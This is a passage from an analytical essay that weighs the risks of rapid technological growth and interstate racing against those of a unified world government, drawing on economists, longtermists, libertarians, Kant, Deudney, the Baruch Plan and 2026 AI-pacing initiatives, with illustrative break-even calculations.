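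Safety policy can make speed less dangerous. Testing wastewater for new diseases protects against one risky experiment or ten at about the same cost, so it is cheaper to do the experiments at the same time. In the 2024 model, once people are paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk unless *ζ* exceeds 1 + *β*/(*γ* − 1), where *γ* measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. With the simulation's values, that limit is 5. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula overstates this effect, since every laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

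A pause also differs from stagnation if people use it to make the next steps safer. Gan models an AI developer that has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe at full speed. The chance falls to about 8 percent if the developer first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then follows its original path at most a year late while spending its spare computing power on safety. These figures rest on one forecasting group's judgments about AI, but the mechanism is general. Safety research continues during the pause, whereas in a stagnant world it would stop along with everything else.

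### Charles Jones on when to stop

The economist Charles Jones reaches less favorable conclusions about growth. In the simplest model of his 2016 paper "Life and Growth", each new idea has a small chance of killing everyone. Rich people gain little from another idea and risk losing a lot, so if the value of extra consumption falls fast enough as they get richer, they eventually stop doing research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that people value safety more as they get richer, but they conclude that growth should speed up.

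In Jones's roulette model, ideas already discovered cannot kill anyone once people stop looking for new ones. This assumption fits a machine that nobody has built yet, but not nuclear weapons, which already exist.

Jones's fuller 2016 model is more favorable to growth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that the model implies only that safety is more valuable than growth and competes with it for researchers. The paper cites the rising share of spending on health as evidence that societies do turn toward safety. But people who buy health care mostly protect themselves and their families, whereas preventing human extinction benefits everyone.

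According to Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration*, Jones finds in his 2024 paper on AI that most people should accept little existential risk in return for economic growth, unless AI would also lengthen lives. In the earlier example, someone with *C* = 100 would accept at most a 10 percent risk of death for infinite wealth. The same person might accept up to 50 percent to double their remaining years, because extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

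In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to a person who cares only about themselves, which is more than a year's output per head. He concludes that spending at least 1 percent of national output a year on AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers.

Actual spending is far lower. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020, or roughly one dollar in every 850,000 of world output. They consider this a great underestimate because it leaves out the cost of regulations and work that also serves other purposes. Even if the true figure were a thousand times higher, it would be about 0.1 percent of output.

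### Nobody is the planner

One would expect low spending if each country decides for itself. Existential safety is a global public good, meaning everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped pay. Suppose 25 equal countries each choose their own safety policy and care only about their own citizens. Each pays the full cost of its precautions but gets one twenty-fifth of the benefit.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate only a single planner. Applying their settings to the 25 countries, and to a world that freezes its technology today, gives roughly these chances of survival:

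| Years from now | Growth with one planner | Growth with 25 separate countries | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86% | 71% | 90% |
| 275 | 74% | 7% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 1% | 34% |
| Forever | 65% | 1% | 0% |

The 25 countries start paying for safety in about 140 years, when the hazard rate is almost 2 percent a year. The single planner starts in about 25 years. The stagnant world never starts, because its people never become rich enough to think it worthwhile. It is still the safest of the three for more than two centuries, and over a thousand years it is far safer than uncoordinated growth.

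The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, and real countries do better than this when they sign treaties or share vaccines. But the comparison shows how much the optimistic result depends on a good planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, regardless of technological progress. The total risk is finite if technology grows slowly enough, but faster growth outruns the safety measures and makes a catastrophe certain. International treaties may also improve on their own timetable, because faster research doesn't speed up diplomacy.

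Free riding leads countries to spend too little on safety, and racing also gives them a reason to spend money on dangerous technology. A comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that fear of conquest can lead governments to fund risky technology however rich their citizens are. A rich country has more to lose from conquest as well as from extinction.

Whether greater wealth leads competitors to stop racing may depend on whether the prize grows too. Currie (2026), in the draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, finds that competitors eventually become rich enough to stop racing, although the outcome is often still inefficient. But Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a certain market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has a negative expected value for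 them. If growth enlarges the market, it could push firms past that size.

A unified world order would have no free riders or rivals, so it could act as the planner in the table's first column. If it stopped inventing, it would move to the last column unless it was willing to pay for safety out of an income that never grew.

Even the successful planner needs enormous power. About 225 years from now, people in the simulation consume about 8 percent of what their technology would allow, but still more than seven times what they consume today. An authority able to withhold the other 92 percent from everyone on Earth might be very hard to remove. Aschenbrenner's 2019 paper mentions the irreversible spread of global authoritarianism in a footnote, as a risk the model does not cover.

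## How longtermist and libertarian authors weigh the two dangers

Longtermist and libertarian views on a unified world order overlap more than the two groups' goals suggest. The longtermist goal of protecting a very long future might seem a reason to favor unification, and the libertarian goal of limiting government power a reason to oppose it. Few authors address all four questions needed for a fair comparison: how probable each catastrophe is, how much it would destroy, whether people could reverse it, and how far unification would change the odds.

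### Delay and permanence

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost if humanity settles space later than it could. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10^13 stars, and that about 10^10 people could live around each. On those assumptions, more than 10^13 potential lives are lost for every second of delay, or about 10^29 if minds can run on computers.

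Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, although these numbers seem to be a reason to progress as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now will probably change the date of settlement by only years or decades. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so for a utilitarian who adds up everyone's well-being, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

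Permanent stagnation would be nearly as bad as extinction, because space would never be settled. At Bostrom's exchange rate between delay and extinction risk, a world government that stopped research for 1,000 years would do as much harm as a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. A one-in-a-million chance that research never resumed would double that harm. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers now mostly use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from extinction or a flawed future, although his title referred to the loss from delay.

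Bostrom's conclusion depends on giving moral weight to people who may never exist. He accepts that someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway should want speed as well as safety, since people alive today would benefit from space settlement only if technology advanced fast enough to keep them alive until then. Arguments for rapid growth are easier to defend on that view.

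### Ord and MacAskill

Ord's estimate of one in six for this century covers every kind of existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites his figures of 10 percent for AI and about 3 percent for engineered pandemics, and reports that he puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5 percent over a hundred years. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only one in a thousand, so he evidently expects humanity to recover from about 49 out of 50 full-scale nuclear wars.

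Ord gives no separate probability for unrecoverable dystopia. It presumably belongs among his "other" human-made risks, to which he assigns a combined probability of one in fifty. In passages that 80,000 Hours quotes, he doubts that Hitler or Stalin had the means to create a truly lasting regime. He thinks AI could make monitoring far more effective, but that encryption and the internet help rebels. He sees only a "credible chance" that the balance will shift toward control.

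MacAskill worries more about stagnation. In *What We Owe the Future*, he compares civilization to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who will tire and fall if they stay still. But he also wants a "morally exploratory" world, in which different societies try different ways of living and better ideas gradually win people over. He therefore sees some reason, though not a decisive one, to delay events he thinks could fix humanity's values for good, including the formation of a world government.

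### Caplan's conditional estimates

Caplan's chapter gives several estimates of the chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours quotes them in full:

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| Everything he knows, with no further assumption | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents remain free to choose | 3% |
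| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The number of countries affects the risk far more than the technology does. The risk is 250 times higher if only one country remains than if the number of countries does not fall, while regulating genetic screening roughly triples it.

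However, Caplan's 25 percent includes both unions that become tyrannical and tyrannies that unite the world by force, because a totalitarian state that conquered everyone else would also reduce the number of countries to one. The risk from a voluntary federation could therefore be much lower. If a world totalitarian government always means that only one country is left, his 5 and 25 percent estimates imply about a 20 percent chance of a single world state in the next thousand years.

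80,000 Hours gives a lower estimate of about 0.3 percent for roughly the next century. It multiplies a 25 percent chance that technology makes permanent entrenchment possible, a 25 percent chance that somebody then tries it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds. Caplan's 5 percent, spread evenly over ten centuries, is about 0.5 percent per century, so the two estimates are closer than they look. They also cover different outcomes, since Caplan's regime has to rule the world but may eventually end, while the one 80,000 Hours considers lasts indefinitely but may control only part of the world.

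The larger disagreement is over how serious the other risks are. Caplan wrote on Econlib in 2008 that, of the dangers in the book containing his chapter, only nuclear war gave him pause. He was not sure that any of the others threatened his readers more than air travel did. If they did not, a world government formed to prevent them would create a risk of tyranny while offering little protection, and he suggested that unification might be the greater threat. A reader replied that AI was far more likely to kill people than plane crashes were, and that the end of civilization would also destroy a future that could last billions of years.

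### Cowen and the length of the future

The economist Tyler Cowen, a libertarian who also wants capable governments, agrees with longtermists that well-being should not count for less just because it lies in the future. In his 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments*, he concludes from this that societies should maximize sustainable economic growth within limits set by human rights. Because small differences in growth compound, he says, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans were if the US economy had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990.

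Cowen differs from Bostrom over how much future there is to protect. He has suggested in talks that civilization may have only another 600 or 700 years. A constant risk of about 13 percent per century would give civilization an average of 700 more years, so he may be nearly as pessimistic about this century as Ord is. But Ord hopes the risk will become very low if humanity gets through the next few centuries. If it never falls, there is no vast future for safety to protect, and growth matters much more. A century of stagnation would take up a seventh of a 700-year future but only one ten-millionth of a billion-year future.

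Cowen's term "sustainable" also covers the stability of civilization, so he would not favor growth regardless of the risk. He does not estimate how unification would affect growth or stability.

### Thiel and the fear of catastrophe

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, argues that fear of catastrophe would bring about a one-world state. He presents this argument through the Antichrist, the deceiver who appears before the end of the world in Christian prophecy. In an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, he discussed two works of fiction from the early twentieth century in which such a ruler takes over the world, though neither author explains convincingly how. Thiel thinks nuclear weapons have since provided an explanation, because people who are frightened enough of annihilation will submit to anyone who promises peace and safety.

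Thiel also makes a political argument that does not depend on the theology. He argues that a world state able to stop dangerous AI research would have to watch what everyone types, and that it could tax people heavily because they would have nowhere else to go. It might also fail to prevent the catastrophe it was created to stop. Thiel accepts that some technologies are dangerous but considers zero growth more dangerous still. He expects politics to become more totalitarian if the economy stops growing, because people could then gain only at one another's expense. Stagnation could therefore lead to tyranny as well as result from it. According to *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of his views, he sees AI as the only promising way to avoid stagnation.

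His mechanism has limited historical support. Fear of the atomic bomb led the United States to propose international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. In the eighty years since, fear of nuclear war has led to treaties and inspections but not to a world government. Fear may be necessary for unification, but rivals who fear each other also have a reason to refuse it.

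Thiel says people should worry about both dangers, but far more about the one-world state because nobody else worries about it. Neglect is a reason to study a danger but is weak evidence of how large it is. 80,000 Hours also considers stable totalitarianism badly neglected and knows of nobody who works on it full time. It still ranks the problem below its top priorities because it seems less likely.

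In his 2025 lectures in San Francisco, Thiel described a modern Antichrist who wants to stop all science. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he named Bostrom, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as advocates of a world government that would do this. That misdescribes Bostrom, who has not endorsed a halt to science or a world government. Reason found the lectures surprisingly libertarian because they warned about financial surveillance and global taxation, but noted that Thiel also praised the CIA for acting as a rogue agency during the Cold War.

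Thiel developed the argument in "The Pope and the Antichrist", a July 2026 essay with Sam Wolfe in the religious journal *First Things*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes the essay's Antichrist as a well-meaning administrator who uses climate change, AI and nuclear war to justify global regulation. Lichtenberg objects that this description fits everyone who wants to regulate Thiel's businesses. An argument that is convenient for Thiel can still be right, but Lichtenberg's stronger objection is that nobody can calmly discuss whether a carbon tax is well designed if its supporters are accused of helping the Antichrist.

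Letters from Leo's *Peter Thiel Accuses Benedict XVI’s Longtime Friend of Being the Antichrist* criticizes Thiel's evidence. Much of Thiel's essay concerns what Pope Benedict XVI secretly believed, and it treats Benedict's silences as clues, so nothing Benedict did or failed to say could count against it. This problem weakens Thiel's reading of Benedict but does not affect his claim about fear.

Thiel also has trouble saying who would stop a world state. Some Christian writers call the power that holds back the Antichrist the *katechon*, and in the lectures he named the United States as the natural candidate for both the *katechon* and the Antichrist. In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, the theologian Wolfgang Palaver (2025) rejects the idea that Christians need such a political protector. Even without the theology, the difficulty remains that a country strong enough to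 prevent world government is also well placed to impose one. After a later lecture series in Nashville, Smiley (2026) pointed out in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* that Thiel himself has great wealth, influence and technology that helps the state watch its citizens.

Thiel cites interstate rivalry as a reason not to restrain AI. In July 2026, according to Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*, he said Pope Leo XIV's calls to regulate AI would slow the United States and give China an advantage. Chinese officials could make the same argument about American progress. If both governments accept it, they are in the kind of race that makes each side cut back on safety.

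### The estimates side by side

Entries in italics are implied by an author's other claims. The rest are stated.

| Author | Probability | Severity | Reversibility | Effect of unification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | No figure for racing or stagnation | Extinction and permanent stagnation both cost nearly everything | *Delay is recoverable, permanent stagnation is not* | Safer if the world is vulnerable, but no overall verdict |
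| Ord | One in six this century for all existential catastrophes | Loss of nearly all potential | A dystopia may end, but with humanity's prospects ruined | *Ending great-power war would remove about 1.7 percentage points of risk* |
| MacAskill | Stagnation could last for centuries or longer | *Very high if it leads to collapse or fixes bad values* | One innovative society might restart growth | Some reason to delay it |
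| 80,000 Hours | 0.3% over a century for stable totalitarianism | As bad as extinction, or worse | Very little hope of recovery | Helps against some risks, but a tyrant could seize the institutions |
| Caplan | 5% over 1,000 years for totalitarianism | Very bad | Lasts at least 1,000 years, *but may end* | The risk is 0.1% if countries do not decrease and 25% if one is left |
| Cowen | *About 13% per century for the end of civilization* | Lost growth compounds | *A short future leaves little time to catch up* | *Good only if growth and stability do not suffer* |
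| Thiel | No figure | Unchecked power and nowhere to escape | *Very hard to reverse from inside* | Could bring tyranny and still fail to prevent catastrophe |

The two camps disagree more about how likely the dangers are than about how bad they would be. Nobody in the table considers permanent tyranny a minor loss, and several longtermists have reservations about world government that a libertarian could accept. Caplan published his warning in a book Bostrom co-edited, and Thiel once helped fund Yudkowsky's research institute.

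### An illustrative break-even

A simple calculation shows which disagreements matter most. Its figures are illustrative, and none of these authors has proposed them. Suppose racing between states has a 5 percent chance of destroying humanity's whole future, and unification would lower that to 1 percent. Suppose also that a locked-in world would keep a tenth of the future's value. Unification then pays if

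*q* < (*d* − *u*)/(1 − *k*)

where *q* is the lock-in risk it adds, *d* and *u* are the racing risks in a divided and a unified world, and *k* is the share of value that a locked-in world keeps. Unification saves 4 percentage points of total loss, and each point of lock-in costs nine-tenths as much, so the limit is 4/0.9, or about 4.4 percentage points.

If a locked-in world kept half the future's value (*k* = 0.5), the limit would be 8 points. If it were as bad as a free future would be good (*k* = −1), the limit would fall to 2 points. 80,000 Hours's figure of 0.3 percent would have to increase about fifteenfold to reach the 4.4-point limit. On Caplan's figures, the risk is 24.9 points higher in a world with a single country than in one where the number of countries does not decrease, which would clearly rule out unification.

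But Caplan's figures cover a thousand years, and racing may be dangerous in every century of that time. Over ten centuries, a risk of 5 percent per century without unification adds up to about 40 percent, while a risk of 1 percent with unification adds up to just under 10 percent. Unification could then add up to about 34 percentage points of lock-in risk and still be worthwhile, which is more than Caplan's 24.9. If unification always removed four-fifths of the racing risk, it would be worthwhile as long as that risk was otherwise above about 3.4 percent per century. Caplan would presumably put the risk far lower.

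The higher limit applies only if the risk of lock-in comes once, when people create the world government. But a government that begins well could become tyrannical centuries later. If that risk recurs each century, the limit is about 4.6 percent per century, close to where the calculation started. Recurring races therefore strengthen the case for unification only if the unified order becomes safer with time, or at least starts out safer than the races it replaces.

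### Waiting before an irreversible choice

A divided world can usually unite later, but unification might be permanent, so people have a reason to delay it if they expect to learn more. Suppose, again over ten centuries, that unification is equally likely to carry a 5 percent or a 55 percent risk of lock-in, and that another century of study would reveal which.

| Choice | Expected share of the future's value |
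|---|---|
| Never unify | 60% |
| Unify now | 63% |
| Wait a century, then unify only if the lock-in risk is low | 71% |

The average lock-in risk is 30 percent, below the 34 percent limit, so uniting now is better than never uniting. Waiting is better than either, even though it means another century of racing.

Waiting a century would be worse than uniting now if people learned nothing in that time, because the expected value of waiting would then be about 61 percent. That is a real possibility, since a divided world can study federations and surveillance systems but cannot observe how a world government behaves without rivals. Waiting is also no use if a race between states causes extinction first. MacAskill's preference for keeping options open is therefore best supported when the danger from racing is moderate and research into safer institutions is making progress.

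### If the future is short anyway

David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* challenges the assumption that there is an enormous future at stake. In his simplest model, every century of human life is worth *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If existential risk is 20 percent per century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century, compared with nearly a thousand times as much if the risk is 0.1 percent. Even permanently cutting the 20 percent risk by 90 percent would be worth just 45 centuries. People who think existential risk is very high therefore have less reason to think that reducing it has astronomical value.

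The main reply is that humanity may be living through a short "time of perils". Suppose risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1 percent. Lowering this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, is then worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same reduction is worth less than half a century. Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far so soon, partly because safety technology can itself be dangerous. A system that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one toward it.

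Background risk also changes the break-even risk of lock-in. Suppose racing risk lasts forever, at 5 percent per century in a divided world and 1 percent in a unified one, and lock-in can happen only at the founding. With no other dangers, civilization's expected future is 19 more centuries in the divided world and 99 in the unified one, so unification is the better choice unless the risk of lock-in is above about 80 percent. If other dangers add a 10 percent risk per century to both worlds, the expected futures shrink to about 6 and 8 centuries. The break-even risk then falls to about 30 percent, because other catastrophes usually end civilization before most of the benefits of peace arrive.

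Thorstad sets aside the possibility that the time of perils ends because AI puts civilization under a single entity able to manage every existential risk. Such an order would lower the background risk as well as the risk from racing, so his argument does not answer the most ambitious case for unification, though it does weaken the case for an order that only keeps the peace.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

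Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. Using Ord's figures, they estimate at least a 17 percent chance that a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster will kill at least 5 billion people in the next century. For an American alive today, this means about a 1 percent risk of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

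They propose a decade of measures such as developing vaccine prototypes, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, funding AI safety research and taking missiles off high alert. They expect these to cost the United States less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years. About four-fifths of the benefit would go to Americans already alive.

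The weakest number is the 0.1-point reduction, which Shulman and Thornley defend as cautious but do not measure. With the other cautious assumptions unchanged, the spending would exceed its benefits if the true reduction were below about 0.06 points.

Caplan uses much the same method. In his Econlib post, he valued a life at $10 million and calculated that a one-in-a-million lifetime risk to seven billion people has an expected cost of $70 billion. At a 1 percent risk, the cost is $700 trillion. A libertarian who accepted Shulman and Thornley's probabilities could therefore support their program without becoming a longtermist.

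Shulman and Thornley also warn longtermists against asking governments for much more. If governments treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important, they could justify very high taxes and strict limits on new technology for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would reject such a policy, so a world government could keep it only by ignoring them. Libertarians fear that a safety program might turn into tyranny in this way.

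Cheaper national measures also reduce the further benefit of unification. If they lowered the racing risk in the one-century example from 5 to 3 percent, and unification could still lower it to 1 percent, unification would be worthwhile only if it added less than about 2.2 percentage points of lock-in risk. Some measures would still need international cooperation. Shulman and Thornley's example is a $1 trillion project that is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost.

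## Arrangements between a world state and unrestrained rivalry

Governments have options between a world state and unrestrained rivalry. They could form a league, join a union with divided powers, put a single technology under international control, or make defense cheaper. The best arrangement would restrain competition in weapons but not in ideas, and would let people undo it if it turned out badly. These aims can conflict, because a state could use a procedure meant for undoing mistakes to leave the arrangement and rearm.

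### Kant's league of free states

Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that standing armies lead states to compete without limit in numbers of soldiers. Peace eventually costs more than a short war, so a state attacks to be rid of the burden. War starts for much the same reason in the model by Bressler and colleagues.

Kant proposed a league of republics that would renounce war with one another but keep their own governments and laws. He thought republics would be cautious because the citizens who had to consent to a war would also have to fight it and pay for it, while a king could start one without giving up any of his own comforts. The league could form around one powerful republic, and others could join over time.

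Kant thought reason ultimately called for a single state of all nations, but he expected states to reject it. He also feared a world monarchy. He argued that laws lose force as a government spreads over more territory, so such a monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. Hanson's modern argument about rot is similar.

The European Union goes further than Kant's league because its members accept common laws, but such a union can still be reversible. Britain left in 2020, and nobody tried to stop it by force. Three years later it made gene-edited crops easier to grow in England, while EU law still treated them as genetically modified. Other Europeans can learn from how the crops do there.

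A league that members can leave may fail when its members need it most. Japan and Germany announced in 1933 that they were leaving the League of Nations, and both went on to start major wars. Kant's rules also forbid states to change one another's constitutions by force, so his republics would have to live beside armed despotisms until the despotisms reformed themselves. A republic's caution about war would also do little to prevent an accident in one of its virus laboratories.

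### Restraining the center as well as the members

In *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that security requires avoiding both anarchy and hierarchy, since people need protection from foreign armies and from their own rulers. He calls this view republican security theory. His alternative is "negarchy", an order in which the parts of a political system restrain both one another and the center.

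Geography sometimes restrains rivals without any political arrangement. Two valleys separated by a mountain need no common institutions until one of them has a cannon that can fire over it. As weapons reach farther, people need political restraints over a larger area. Deudney thinks that area is now the whole world, and concludes that a world government based on mutual restraint has become necessary.

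His historical example, in *The Philadelphian system* (2009), is the American Union from 1787 to 1861. The Constitution barred the states from keeping troops or warships in peacetime without the consent of Congress, but they had their own militias. The federal army was tiny, with about 16,000 soldiers in 1860 for a population of 31 million. Neither the other states nor the federal government could easily conquer a state.

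The Union left the states free to adopt very different laws, including laws on slavery, and enslaved people took advantage of this by escaping to the North. In 1850 Congress made escape within the Union much harder with a law that required officials in free states to help return them. Thousands went on to Canada, which was outside the Union. A world union that passed such a law would leave people no outside country to flee to. The Union was also hard to undo. The states had kept the peace for 74 years through mutual restraint, but they had not settled whether a member could leave. When the southern states tried to leave to protect slavery, the war that followed killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

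Takashi Inoguchi (2008), reviewing *Bounding Power*, objects that Deudney does not explain how the world would reach such a government without the violence and hierarchy his theory is meant to avoid. Nuclear states would have to give up their weapons, for example, and it is unclear who would persuade them. The American states could unite more easily because they had just fought a war on the same side and none of them could quickly destroy the others.

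### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed international control of just one technology, atomic energy. The proposal built on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, drawn up by a group of experts including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The group thought inspections alone would not be enough (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*), so it proposed that a United Nations agency own the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant, while states could continue peaceful research.

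The report also proposed that the agency spread its plants among countries, so that no state would be left with all of them if the system broke down. A state has less to fear from joining if it knows that a breakdown would not leave it helpless. Few proposals for world authority have included a comparable safeguard.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), to the United Nations that June. Only the new authority could do research on atomic explosives. Other atomic research would stay open under license, and the authority would keep revising the line between dangerous and safe work. No country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator from punishment. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, delegates privately criticized the veto clause as "unrealistic".

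On paper the plan separated weapons from ideas well, but the separation was less secure than it looked. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the earlier report counted on "denaturing" nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb, which turned out to be technically impossible. Baruch warned that the public overestimated this safeguard.

Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that states ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, with the veto left in place. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would first have revealed its uranium resources, while the United States kept its bombs until the last stage. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that it would have to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue. The Soviet plan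 had the opposite fault, because the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check that others were not building bombs.

Zaidi and Dafoe consider this problem close to insoluble. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb. Better diplomacy would probably not have helped either, since Stalin was already committed to building a bomb and many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect ended the plan. The Soviet Union first tested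 an atomic bomb in August 1949.

The dispute over the veto mattered less than Baruch thought. Critics pointed out at the time that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could punish it only by threatening war, with or without a vote. Los Alamos National Laboratory, in its account of the episode, says the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. This approach was less threatening, but it depended on American and Soviet goodwill, which was disappearing.

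A weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, followed in 1957. It inspects civilian nuclear plants but does not own them. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests, as one possible lesson, that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. The later record gives this some support. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. American promises to defend allies also helped limit the spread. Partial measures did not, however, stop the superpowers from building tens of thousands of warheads.

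### Could one superpower do the job?

Bostrom's case for global governance covers only the most dangerous activities, so a dominant superpower could satisfy it by banning a few weapons everywhere and otherwise leaving other countries alone.

The United States came closest to having such power between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the bomb. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favored using force to stop the Soviet Union from building one. A superpower might therefore have to start a war to gain the power to prevent later ones. Other states would also have to trust it with the weapons it denied to them.

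A superpower that enforces a ban on a few weapons might not stay dominant. If its economy were twice the size of a rival's but grew by 2 percent a year while the rival's grew by 5 percent, the rival would catch up in about 24 years. The superpower could accept the end of its authority or hold back the rival's industry and science. Holding them back would extend the ban into control over ideas, so the arrangement stays limited to weapons only if the superpower is willing to lose its lead.

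### Making defense cheaper

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests reducing the danger without putting anyone in charge. In his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", he proposes speeding up technologies that favor defense, such as air filtration, vaccines, secure software and infrastructure that keeps working when parts of it fail. He calls the approach "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralized or democratic. Many states and communities could then coexist without needing to dominate one another to be safe. He cites Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent, as an example of how conditions that favor defense protect self-government.

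This proposal barely affects competition in ideas, and a government can stop funding a bad program at any time. The main objection is that many technologies serve both attack and defense. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate "the lions from the lambs". Nielsen also cites researchers who were trying to control mouse populations by making the animals infertile and accidentally made mousepox far deadlier. Later work produced a form that killed even vaccinated mice.

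Von Neumann's point applies to some defenses more than others. Research on how viruses evade vaccines could help an attacker directly, while air filters would help one very little. But if only one country had filters, it could release a virus with less fear for its own people. Governments could reduce that danger by publishing filter designs and helping other countries install them, though each would be tempted to leave the expense to others.

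The order of invention matters too. Nielsen points out that a missile shield's effects depend on whether it arrives before or after many countries have long-range missiles. But no order would help against a black ball if no defense against it were possible. People would have to suppress the research that leads to it, which Buterin's decentralized approach could not do alone.

### Space as an exit

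If a world authority governed all of Earth, people might still escape it by settling elsewhere. A colony on Mars could permit research that Earth had banned and send the results back by radio within about 22 minutes. Settlement would also let some people survive a catastrophe on Earth. At first, the colony would have little independence, because it would need spare parts and medicines from Earth and would have to obey whoever supplied them. It would also have to be founded before a world authority could forbid the launches.

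In his 2020 book *Dark Skies*, Deudney replies that settlement would create new rivalries. Colonies would develop different interests and perhaps, over time, different biology, with no government over them all. Their ordinary equipment would also be dangerous. A 1,000-ton cargo ship hitting Earth at 10 kilometers a second would have the energy of about 12 kilotons of TNT, close to the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A colony able to steer asteroids could do far more harm. Deudney also fears that whoever controlled the space around Earth could use it to dominate everyone below. He therefore wants to put off colonizing space.

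His warning is strongest for settlements within the solar system, where colonies could reach one another but might not share a government. Distance might better protect societies around different stars. Settlement widens competition in ideas but does not restrain weapons, and it would be hard to undo once the colonies were self-sufficient. A longtermist who fears permanent stagnation on Earth might accept that risk, but would have reason to agree on rules for asteroids and large spacecraft first.

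### Pacing AI in 2026

Current attempts to restrain AI are much looser than the Baruch Plan. In "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to match it. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China, as Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions". Four days later six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a pledge to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, and neither it nor the dialogue limits the speed of development. These steps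 would be easy to undo, but so far they restrain very little. A limit on pace would also be hard to confine to weapons, because the same AI model might help design both vaccines and viruses. Political institutions are also slow to act, a problem Amodei had raised earlier in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

### Keeping a narrow authority narrow and a weak one working

A written list of powers would not be enough to keep an authority narrow, because the list has to change as science does. Under the Baruch Plan, the agency that knew most about atomic energy would have had great influence over which work counted as dangerous. Baruch also hoped that controls on atomic weapons would later extend to biological weapons, gas and perhaps war itself. Each extension might be sensible, but together they could turn a narrow agency into a world government that nobody had voted for.

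States could give the power to change what is banned to a separate body, or let the authority's powers lapse every twenty years unless members renewed them. A mistaken ban would then end without a revolution. But a state that wanted the forbidden weapon could refuse to renew.

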